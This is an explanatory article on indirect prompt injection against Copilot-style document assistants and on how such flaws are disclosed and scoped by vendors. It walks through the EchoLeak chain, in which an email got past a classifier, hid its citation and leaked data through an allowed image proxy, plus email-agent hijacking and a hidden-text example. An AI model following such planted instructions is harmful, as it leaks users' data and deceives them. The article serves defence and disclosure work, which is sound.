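# How prompt-injection flaws in Copilot-style document assistants are reported, fixed and governed

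## How can a document give instructions to an AI assistant?

A document assistant is an AI product that reads a user's emails, files, chats or web pages in order to answer questions, draft text or carry out tasks. Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the best known, works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams and can draw on material that the employee using it has permission to open. Much of that material comes from other people, some of them strangers. Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone other than the user places instructions in such material, so that the assistant follows them as though the user had given them. ("Prompt" is the trade's word for the text that goes into a model. Microsoft also calls the attack cross-prompt injection, or XPIA.)

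Researchers have found flaws of this kind in many AI vendors' products. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Google Bard, Amazon Q, GitHub Copilot Chat and Slack. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which stolen data could leave. After such a fix, the model is still as likely as before to follow a stranger's instructions, because of how these products combine their input.

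### From the inbox to the answer

A typical document assistant works in five steps.

1. Content arrives. Someone sends an email, shares a file or publishes a web page. An email's sender needs only the recipient's address.
2. The product retrieves some of it. When the user asks a question, software around the model searches the available material and picks out passages that look relevant. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
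3. The product joins the retrieved passages, the user's question and the vendor's own standing instructions (the system prompt) into one text.
4. A large language model reads that text and writes an answer.
5. The product displays the answer, with any links and images in it, or acts on it, for instance by sending a message.

Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, a service that reaches the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats (Itay Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Microsoft has not disclosed how Copilot ranks what it finds. For explanation, Ravia assumes a common design in which the software turns every passage into a point in a mathematical space, places passages of similar meaning close together, and selects those nearest to the question. Under that design, the software would choose between an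 outsider's email and the company's own files by relevance alone.

### One text, two kinds of content

Injection becomes possible when the assistant joins the user's question and other text, such as a stranger's email, into one input. A language model takes a single text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, explains that the model therefore cannot tell which part of the text came from which source.

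An assistant can follow instructions in a document even when the writer meant no harm. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated an email client on Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, and instructed it to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, written for a human reader by a colleague named Daniel, was about a team-building event and asked for a confirmation in reply. The model called the function that sends email and confirmed.

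The same researchers proposed a way to measure the problem. Take a task *s* (rate the sentiment of a text), some data *d* (a sentence about a product launch) and a short probe *x* (a request to say what a group of crows is called). Run the model *g* once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and compare the outputs:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

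Here D measures how far two distributions of output differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that just joins its two inputs together scores zero, because both arrangements produce the same text. A model that never executes anything in the data would score high.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a commercial model, so the researchers check whether a telltale word appears in the output. If the probe asks what a group of crows is called, the word is "murder", which is unlikely to appear in a sentiment rating otherwise. They take the cases in which the word appears when the probe is an instruction. The practical score is the share of those cases in which the word does not appear when the probe is data. They built a set of 9,160 such items, and none of the models they tested reached high separation. Rewording the prompt or retraining the model either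 helped little or made the model less useful. The models date from 2024 and the probes are trivial, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a real attack would succeed against a current product, but they do support the narrower claim that the separation is missing.

Vendors use tags to label which text comes from the user and which is the output of a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) attributes this to how models identify the speaker, which depends much more on how a passage sounds than on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's internal signals showed the least confusion about the speaker to 70%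 where they showed the most.

SQL injection is a similar, older problem that has largely been solved. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text is never interpreted as a command. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous. He agrees with Willison that the cause is the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, but worries that developers who hear "injection" will expect an equally complete cure, even though a model has no separate input for data and may never have one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy",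 meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own.

### Injection and jailbreaks

People often confuse indirect injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model ignore its rules and give a forbidden answer. In indirect injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, and may never see the text containing the attacker's instructions.

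Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, and his later essay explains why the distinction matters. Developers who confuse the two assume the worst outcome is a chatbot embarrassing its maker with a recipe for napalm, and they conclude that the problem isn't theirs. The confusion also misdirects defences. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against a request that would be proper if it came from the user, such as forwarding a file. Zverev and colleagues argue that the source of such an instruction is what matters.

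The meaning of "prompt injection" remains unsettled. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP, a non-profit body that ranks software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls the injection "direct" when the attacker is the user. Anyone comparing two vendors' policies on "prompt injection" has to check which of these attacks each policy covers.

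### A supplier's price list

In a hypothetical case, a flour mill sends a bakery chain its new price list. The bottom of the file contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any AI assistant reading it to describe the mill as the best-value supplier. When the chain's buyer later asks her assistant to compare flour suppliers, it recommends the mill.

When the file arrived, a scanner could have removed any text that human readers can't see. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it works only against hidden text. The mill could have put the same line in ordinary small print, and Microsoft notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise attacks, might have flagged the line by its content before the main model read it. But the line is short and polite, and much honest marketing copy looks similar.

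A retrieval rule could have excluded files from outside the company. This would certainly have worked, but it would also have left the assistant with nothing to compare, since every supplier's price list comes from outside.

When it combined the texts, the product could have marked the price list as untrusted and told the model not to follow any instructions inside the marks. Microsoft calls its version of this technique spotlighting and classes it as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely but does not rule it out.

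The model might then have ignored the line, or reported it to the buyer as an oddity. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection in the input from the success of the attack, which people tend to conflate. Many models could read the mill's line over the years, and the attack could succeed with only some of them. A detector that has learned to spot such lines does not show which models would follow them.

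Most commercial products now have firm controls at the display stage, but these would not have helped here because they are designed to catch data on its way out or an action the user has not approved. The buyer's assistant only showed her an opinion that a seller had planted. A reference to the mill's own price list beside the recommendation might have made her suspicious. If the assistant had also been about to place an order, a request for her approval would have given her a second chance to notice.

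Nobody stole anything from the bakery, so it is debatable whether this is a security flaw. Microsoft considers an injection a vulnerability when it has a security impact on the user, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

### What theft requires

Willison's condition for data theft is that an assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. An assistant that meets all three conditions is open to theft by anyone who can get text in front of it, but the theft fails if any one is missing. The bakery's assistant meets the first two by design, since it would be of little use if it read no private files or outside mail. Whether its data can be stolen therefore depends on the third, a way to send data out, called an exfiltration channel.

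The channels an attacker can use to get data out are easy to overlook. Microsoft describes one that uses images. When an answer contains an image, the user's browser fetches it from the web address given in the answer. If that address belongs to the attacker and contains the stolen text, fetching the image sends the text to the attacker without the user clicking anything. A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. A tool that can write to a public website can send data out directly. Even if an outsider can only see whether the assistant calls a tool, that leaks one bit of information.

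Willison's test covers only data theft. The mill example required only untrusted content. Another of Microsoft's examples, an injection that makes an assistant send phishing links to the user's colleagues, requires no access to secrets.

### EchoLeak

All three conditions held in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025. Over 10,000 businesses had adopted the product by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of the startup Aim Security, spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. They found that an outsider could extract confidential data by sending an employee one email, and they named the flaw EchoLeak.

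Microsoft had defences at most stages of the attack, and Ravia describes in order how they failed. A classifier should have caught the email before the model saw it, but the email read like a note to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic attacks for training such classifiers. The email was also long and covered many ordinary office subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it in answer to an innocent question. Nothing then stopped an outsider's text from referring to internal material in the same context. Following the email's instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information there and wrote it into a web address.

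The remaining safeguards were meant to stop data from leaving. Copilot's filter removed outside links and images from answers, but it missed those written in a less common format. The next safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load images. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker's. Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, but instructions in the email led it to leave the email out, so the victim could not see where the attack came from.

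In this chain, the link filter and the list of permitted sites contained ordinary web-security mistakes that engineers know how to correct. The classifier and the model failed because the email was well written, and engineers have no equivalent fix for that.

Aim describes EchoLeak as "zero-click", meaning that the attack needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Some press accounts went further, and *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning the user's mail in the background and acting on what it finds. However, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that in Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email, which leads Copilot to retrieve that email. An employee who never used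 Copilot would have been safe from this version of the attack.

Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case of an injection weaponised to take data from a working product is too broad. *Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. That attack needed one click, so Aim can fairly claim the first zero-click chain in a widely used assistant. "Weaponised" is also a strong word for an attack that, according to Microsoft, nobody had used on a customer.

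Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But the company's question-and-answer page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, mentions labels that restrict the use of sensitive data and an option to keep Copilot from reading external email. The second would seem to block the attack at retrieval. The page also says the default configuration very likely left organisations at risk, which may be all that Ravia meant.

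Ravia also proposed a new term, "LLM scope violation", for an outsider's text that makes a model access privileged data. He argued that a specific name can help people build defences. "Buffer overflow" covers a broad family of memory errors, and programmers built a specific defence against one branch only after naming it. Willison (2025), in a note published the same day under the same title as Ravia's, saw nothing new to name, because models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. He is surely right about the cause, though a name for the boundary that the attack crossed may still help whoever has to defend it.

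### From report to public record

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates security reports about Microsoft's products. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The silence before publication, known as an embargo, keeps the method from attackers while the product is still vulnerable, but it also prevents customers from learning about the flaw.

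Aim withheld its research for about five months, until the repair was complete. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then discovered further problems around the flaw in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May. Gruss called the delay "on the (very) high side" and attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to bring in the right Microsoft teams and explain the flaw to them.

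Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could make the change there, and customers received it without doing anything. A server-side fix like this avoids the weeks or months that organisations often take to install updates. However, customers cannot check a version number to see whether they have the fix, or work out afterwards which day they stopped being exposed.

The public record of the flaw is a CVE, an identifier and short entry that gives the security industry a common way to refer to a vulnerability. Vendors can assign CVE numbers for their own products, as Microsoft did here. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April, two months before the entry became public. The entry consists mainly of one sentence, which states that command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The field for affected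 versions contains only a dash, and a tag marks the product as an exclusively hosted service. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and published the entry purely for transparency, since customers had nothing left to do.

Microsoft's CVE entry and Aim's research both appeared on 11 June 2025. (The copy of Ravia's article on the site of Cato Networks, where his team now works, is dated 31 May, but the press reports agree on June.) Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know, but neither the CVE entry nor Aim's research includes evidence that would let an outsider check.

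## How do researchers report a prompt-injection flaw to a vendor?

Aim Labs had to report EchoLeak only to Microsoft, which has a well-known team for receiving such reports. Reporting is harder for many other researchers. Their attack may affect dozens of products or work only some of the time, and the only contact address they can find may be for customer support.

Researchers follow a procedure from ordinary software, which the security community has practised for about thirty years, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between for vendors and the people who find flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *Why This Guide* reduces the process to two questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?", which people repeat until the answers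 are "nothing" and "no one". The diagram in CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* shows a coordinator and the organisation that deploys the product taking part only sometimes. With a document assistant, leaving that organisation out is a problem because it is often the employer whose files are at risk.

### Finding someone to tell

If an outsider's text makes an assistant leak a file, that is a security problem, so the report belongs with the vendor's security team rather than with whoever handles offensive answers. Finding the right address can take some effort. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that developers often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing options, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent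 to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established route for disclosure. Where a channel exists, its rules on scope and payment determine how the vendor will treat the report.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for a flaw. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers in AI agents that manage people's email: the language model, the framework that assembles the prompt and carries out the model's requests, and the email service. A different company may make each layer. If a stranger's message leads the agent to delete mail, the application's developer can blame the model for obeying, while the model's developer can blame the application for not asking the user first. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between AI security and established disclosure practice, lists getting the right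 party to take responsibility for a flaw as a problem that needs more research. Until it is solved, it is sensible to report the flaw to whoever can change the component that failed and tell the others that the report exists.

### Showing harm to someone else

A tester needs two accounts to demonstrate an indirect injection, because tricking the assistant in her own chat into returning her own files doesn't show harm to anyone else. One account sends the malicious content, and the other plays the victim and uses the assistant normally. She should own both accounts, and the leaked data should be a secret she planted. This keeps other people's data out of the experiment and may also help her legally.

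Wu and colleagues state their assumptions in a form other reporters could copy. Their attacker knows the victim's email address and can send mail to it. He has no access to the victim's device, password or mail server, and he cannot change the agent's standing instructions or what the user asks. The damage he can do depends on the permissions the user has given the agent, and is smaller if the agent can search and draft but not send, so a report should list those permissions too.

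Evidence that an attack worked should come from outside the model, because the model's reply may state that a file was forwarded when it wasn't, or leave out that it was. Wu and colleagues could not see inside the commercial agents they tested, so their software counted an attack as successful only when its effects were observable from outside. For a data leak, that could mean the planted secret arriving in the attacker's mailbox.

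### Recording a result that varies

A report about installed software gives a version number, so the vendor's engineer can install that version and try to reproduce the flaw, but a hosted assistant usually doesn't show users its version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location, which matters for local law. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Yet most reporting forms have few fields beyond the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

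The reporter therefore has to volunteer the exact time of each attempt, the type of account and the settings in force. These can stand in for a version number because the vendor can match them against its own records. Screen recordings and saved outputs also matter, since a change on the vendor's servers may make the flaw impossible to reproduce.

Then there is the success rate. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

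(1 − *p*)^*n*

Wu and colleagues measured how much an attack's success rate, *p*, can vary. Existing attacks, which openly tell the agent to do something other than its task, worked in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. Their own attack, which imitates technical notices from the mail system so that the agent mistakes a harmful action for routine maintenance, worked in 353 of 480 trials, or 73.54%. A vendor's engineer who tries their attack five times will almost certainly see it work. With an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, five attempts have a 77% chance of producing nothing, and the engineer may close the report as impossible to reproduce. A reporter who writes "4 successes in 80 attempts" guards against this and gives the vendor a figure to compare with its own after the repair.

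An attack that rarely succeeds can still do harm, because an outsider can send the same email to a thousand employees or send one employee several versions. When Wu and colleagues tested 63 commercial applications, they needed fewer than two attempts on average for the first success and eventually hijacked all of them.

Vendors have less and less time to work such things out themselves. The CVE Program (2026), which assigns public identifiers to vulnerabilities, held a forum in July on finding vulnerabilities with AI. According to the forum's notes, rising numbers of reports are adding to the work of triage, validation, repair and CVE assignment.

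### Agreeing a date

The finder and the vendor must then agree on when to make the finding public. Ninety days from the report is a common waiting period in the software industry. This gives the vendor time to write a patch and, ideally, customers time to install it before attackers read about the flaw.

A ninety-day disclosure period suits AI services poorly. Customers don't install the fix themselves, so they don't need the part of the period set aside for installing it. If the vendor repairs the service in a week, waiting another eleven weeks to publish mainly delays customers from learning that they were exposed. In other cases ninety days is too short, as it would have been for EchoLeak, which took five months to fix.

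It can also be hard to tell when a flaw has been fixed. Longpre and colleagues observe that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which makes it difficult to judge whether a flaw is present. A vendor that blocks one exfiltration channel stops the reported attack, but another researcher may find a different channel. If the vendor replaces the model for commercial reasons, the attack may stop working even though no one fixed the flaw, and it may work again on the next model.

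A single publication date suits a flaw that affects one vendor. But if the same technique works on many vendors' products, publishing as soon as the first vendor finishes its fix exposes the other vendors' customers.

These are reasons to be flexible about the number of days, but much weaker reasons to have no deadline. The usual alternative is to publish after the fix, which lets the vendor set the date, so a vendor that never replies could keep a finding secret forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that the older norm was a limited embargo of a few months, during which the finder could still tell other affected parties in private. They regard it as a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors, and warn that researchers who lose faith in the process sometimes publish everything at once, citing an independent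 researcher who recently released six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

Some evidence suggests that deadlines and disclosure speed up repairs, though it comes from conventional software. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and others, which found that disclosure greatly accelerated vendors' patches. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that four decades of disclosure practice have often shortened the time between discovery and repair, but adds that flaws in machine learning are often fundamentally different. Such pressure may not speed up repairs as much when the vendor does not know how to fix the underlying weakness. It can still lead the vendor to block a route by which data could leak, or to warn customers, who can then switch the feature off.

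A fixed publication date may work best if the researcher decides separately how much to publish. On day 90 the researcher could disclose that the flaw exists, what it exposes and what customers can do about it. If the attack still works, the researcher could delay publishing the method, provided the vendor can show progress and name a new date.

### Testing again after the fix

When the vendor reports a repair, the researcher should repeat the attack, using the formula above to estimate how many times. If the attack used to succeed 74% of the time, three failures in a row are already good evidence of a change, since they would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If it used to succeed 5% of the time, it takes 59 consecutive failures to reach similar confidence (a 95% chance of having seen at least one success if the old rate still held). Few people will have the patience to do that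 by hand, so a small script is worth writing at the start.

Even 59 failed attempts may show only that the vendor has blocked one wording. The retest should include a few rewritten versions of the message and, if possible, another way to send the data out. The researcher should also repeat an ordinary task with harmless content. If the assistant no longer reads external email at all, the attack will fail, but the assistant will also be unable to do ordinary tasks with that email, and the vendor may later undo the change.

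### Deciding how much to publish

With a conventional flaw, a researcher can explain the mistake in a program and leave out the code that exploits it. Writing that code takes skill, so the omission slows attackers down. In prompt injection, the exploit is often a paragraph of plain English that anyone can paste into an email. Leaving out the exact text still helps, but a competent attacker can work out most of it from a clear description of the technique.

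However, other vendors also need to know the technique. A maker of email agents who reads only that "an AI agent" was vulnerable to "a crafted message" learns nothing that helps protect their product. Publishing the method is easier to justify when readers can act on it immediately. Wu and colleagues published the idea behind their attack together with a defence in which the agent checks the real state of the mailbox before acting on a message about that state. They report that this check blocked the attack effectively and that existing applications did not perform it.

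Researchers can also withhold CVE identifiers. A public CVE entry normally names a product, so once the technique is published, listing the CVEs for unrepaired products would show attackers where to try it. It may be wise to publish only how many CVEs there are until the repairs are done, though readers will have to take that count on trust.

Some findings never get a CVE. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* describes a weakness that the security firm Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT published a vulnerability note on it, but it did not receive a CVE.

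### Telling many vendors at once

Wu and colleagues reported the same kind of attack to 67 vendors. Of these, 22 formally acknowledged the risk, including all four of the major agent frameworks, and the work had led to 16 CVE identifiers by the time of writing. Most accounts of disclosure cover only one finder and one vendor, usually in a case that ended well enough that both were willing to discuss it.

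About two-thirds of the vendors had not formally acknowledged a flaw that let a stranger operate a customer's mailbox. That is a poor result, but the figures for acknowledgements and CVEs don't show each vendor's reason. A vendor may have missed the message, judged it out of scope or repaired the product without replying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer may also fear creating a record that could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. The figures also don't show how many products are now safe, since a vendor can acknowledge a risk or receive a CVE number long before it repairs anything.

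The sample also limits what one can conclude, because it included only makers of email agents and the frameworks beneath them. A small company with one application may have no security staff. The one-third rate is a fair warning to anyone who plans to contact many such vendors, but it doesn't estimate how Microsoft or Google would respond. The makers of all four major frameworks replied, possibly because larger projects have people assigned to answer reports, but four cases are too few to tell.

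*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) is a useful comparison because it describes a flaw that involves no prompt injection. It showed that someone watching a user's encrypted traffic can often tell what the user is asking a chatbot about. Many chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of such conversations with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one.

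McDonald and Bar Or report that they worked with providers on initial countermeasures. Because 28 is the number of models, several of them from the same company, and not the number of vendors told, it cannot be used to calculate a response rate to compare with the 22 of 67.

Providers also had reasons to be more receptive to *Whisper Leak*. Its authors, McDonald and Bar Or, both work at Microsoft, which presumably makes it easier to reach the right person at another large company. The flaw was also easier to act on, because a provider can pad its packets or send words in larger groups without changing the model. McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies, and each reduced the leak, though none gave complete protection. The case does show that rival providers can act on a shared weakness when someone brings them a measurement and a list of partial remedies. An independent researcher with an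 injection that works on one product in three should expect slower responses.

### A common form for reports

If a flaw affects several vendors, the finder currently has to describe it again for each one. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS's). Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight passed information on to other organisations. Recipients said they need to know whether the finder has already published or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms covered this.

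The researchers' solution is FLARE-AI, an open-source website that produces one report for many recipients. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site gives guidance on the proper authorities and does not take a report. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The site then creates a file that software can read and sort. Reporters can just download the file, or have the site send it to the developers, government agencies and incident databases they choose.

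For a prompt-injection flaw that affects several assistants, this could save days of copying. It would not make any of the recipients reply.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues tested the design with 49 experts who might use it, from 32 organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Most of the organisations were North American or European. The security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They had trouble with ambiguous terms and with questions that had no "unknown" option, and the designers corrected these. This is reasonable evidence that the form is usable, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether it leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

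### What CERT/CC brings to AI flaws

FLARE-AI relies on CERT/CC to coordinate repairs, which a form can't do. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* compares FLARE-AI with VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for reporting and coordinating software vulnerabilities, and explains that an organisation receiving a FLARE-AI report can coordinate the repair among the affected vendors.

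CERT/CC was interested in this subject before the current products existed. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) considered what would happen, from discovery through to response, if flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE identifiers. They saw no clear line of communication between the academics who find such flaws and the people who run the systems, and thought that identifiers might help create one. In 2023 their institute decided that AI needed its own incident-response team. The team's leaders described its first months in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

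*Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024), by Householder and eight co-authors, draws on CERT/CC's casework. Longpre and colleagues cite it as evidence that the established coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws as part of their normal work. They add that people who report AI flaws still rarely use these coordinators, and that AI researchers are less likely than software security experts to have heard of them. The gap that Spring and Householder described in 2021 evidently remains.

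### The case that no safe route exists

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more critical, though they write about jailbreaks. They argue that many vendors offer no official way to report one, that existing bounty programmes impose sweeping non-disclosure agreements, and that developers grade the severity of reports against rubrics outsiders can't see. They draw partly on their own experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated response. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Even with those contacts, he finds that companies dispute the severity of findings and decide on their own when to make changes.

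Only some of this applies to prompt injection. The programmes that exclude jailbreaks concentrate on conventional security problems, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave give stolen company data and access to other users' accounts as examples. An injection that steals a file resembles those, so its finder can often report it through a programme that excludes jailbreaks. The complaint about non-disclosure agreements applies to both. Under the agreements they describe, a researcher who reports a technique to one vendor may not be free to warn the next, which someone with 67 vendors to contact needs to do. They also describe an exception, Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks, which requires no such agreement. Its researchers may report the same finding to other vendors and publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

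Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected developer under a limited embargo and help the finder publish afterwards. *Position* also calls for an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. The main risk is that such a body would hold a collection of attacks that still work. FLARE-AI avoids this by storing no reports centrally, but an organisation that grades attacks and tracks the fixes has to store them, so it would need very good security.

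## Which reports do vendors accept as vulnerabilities?

A vendor that receives a report of prompt injection has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, which customers will expect it to fix, or just how the product works. It also has to decide whether to pay the person who reported it. Many vendors run bug bounties, programmes that pay for reports, but these usually cover fewer flaws than the vendor considers vulnerabilities, so a vendor may fix a flaw without paying the researcher who found it.

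Vendors publish rules on which reports they will consider, and call those reports "in scope". For prompt injection, whether the largest vendors accept a report depends mostly on who is harmed. They tend to accept reports of attacks on another user and reject reports of what a user does to her own session.

### What 264 vendors publish

Piao and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of these rules, reading policies published up to August 2025. They took their list of companies from Gartner, a market-research firm that publishes product listings for business buyers. They chose nine AI categories, including generative AI apps and code assistants, and counted each company once, which left 264 vendors. For each vendor, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web and collections of security.txt files (standard files that give a website's security contact), then checked the company's own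 site.

Of the vendors, 36% (96) had no way to submit reports, 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% (21) gave only an address or a similar contact.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text of those vendors' policies into 422 short passages, each expressing one idea, and labelled them by subject. To check that the labels did not depend on one person's judgement, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high for this kind of work, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two people agree on everything.

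They then counted how often the policies put each type of problem in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 cases (71%) and jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%). These samples are small, so the percentages are imprecise. A different outcome in two of the 14 cases could have moved the prompt injection figure to 57% or 86%. Most of the 264 vendors have published no position on prompt injection.

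The table also has a single row for prompt injection, so it doesn't show whether the four exclusions cover attacks by outsiders or only users who manipulate their own assistant. Microsoft accepts reports of the first kind but excludes the second.

Vendors were most consistent when they described a problem by its result. No policy excluded unauthorised access to data, whatever technique the attacker used. This suggests that a report titled "an outsider can read an employee's files" fits more vendors' rules than the same report titled "prompt injection in the email assistant".

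### Why vendors exclude AI problems

Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI problems of any type. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven considered the behaviour expected for the model. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce consistently, and four considered the risk low. GitHub, for example, accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Two vendors, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem directly.

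Vendors can reasonably require a report to show impact. Poor reproducibility is a weaker reason to reject a report, since the finder can give a success rate. The weakest reason is that the vendor has no patch. Lacking a patch may be a good reason not to run a bounty, which pays for problems that engineers can fix one at a time, but a flaw that is hard to fix leaves customers no safer than one that is easy to fix.

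### Three approaches

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three groups by their approach to AI reports.

Forty-six vendors are classed as proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain which AI reports they want, usually with definitions or examples. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or attack types to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

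The largest group, 115 vendors, doesn't mention AI in its policies, but these vendors may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection make its agent run an attacker's code, even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. Also, 49 of the 115 vendors take reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI categories to their forms, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor will accept the report.

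The remaining 103 vendors are "restrictive", though that label is harsh for most of them. Only seven refused AI reports outright, as Tripadvisor did for attacks on its AI systems. The other 96 have no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors are young companies that have put growth ahead of security processes.

The group sizes are approximate. The study counts 48 vendors that mention AI, but the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53. It also dates a note on prompt injection in Asana's policy to 2020, two years before Willison coined the term. Neither problem affects the main finding that most vendors had not told researchers how they would handle an AI report.

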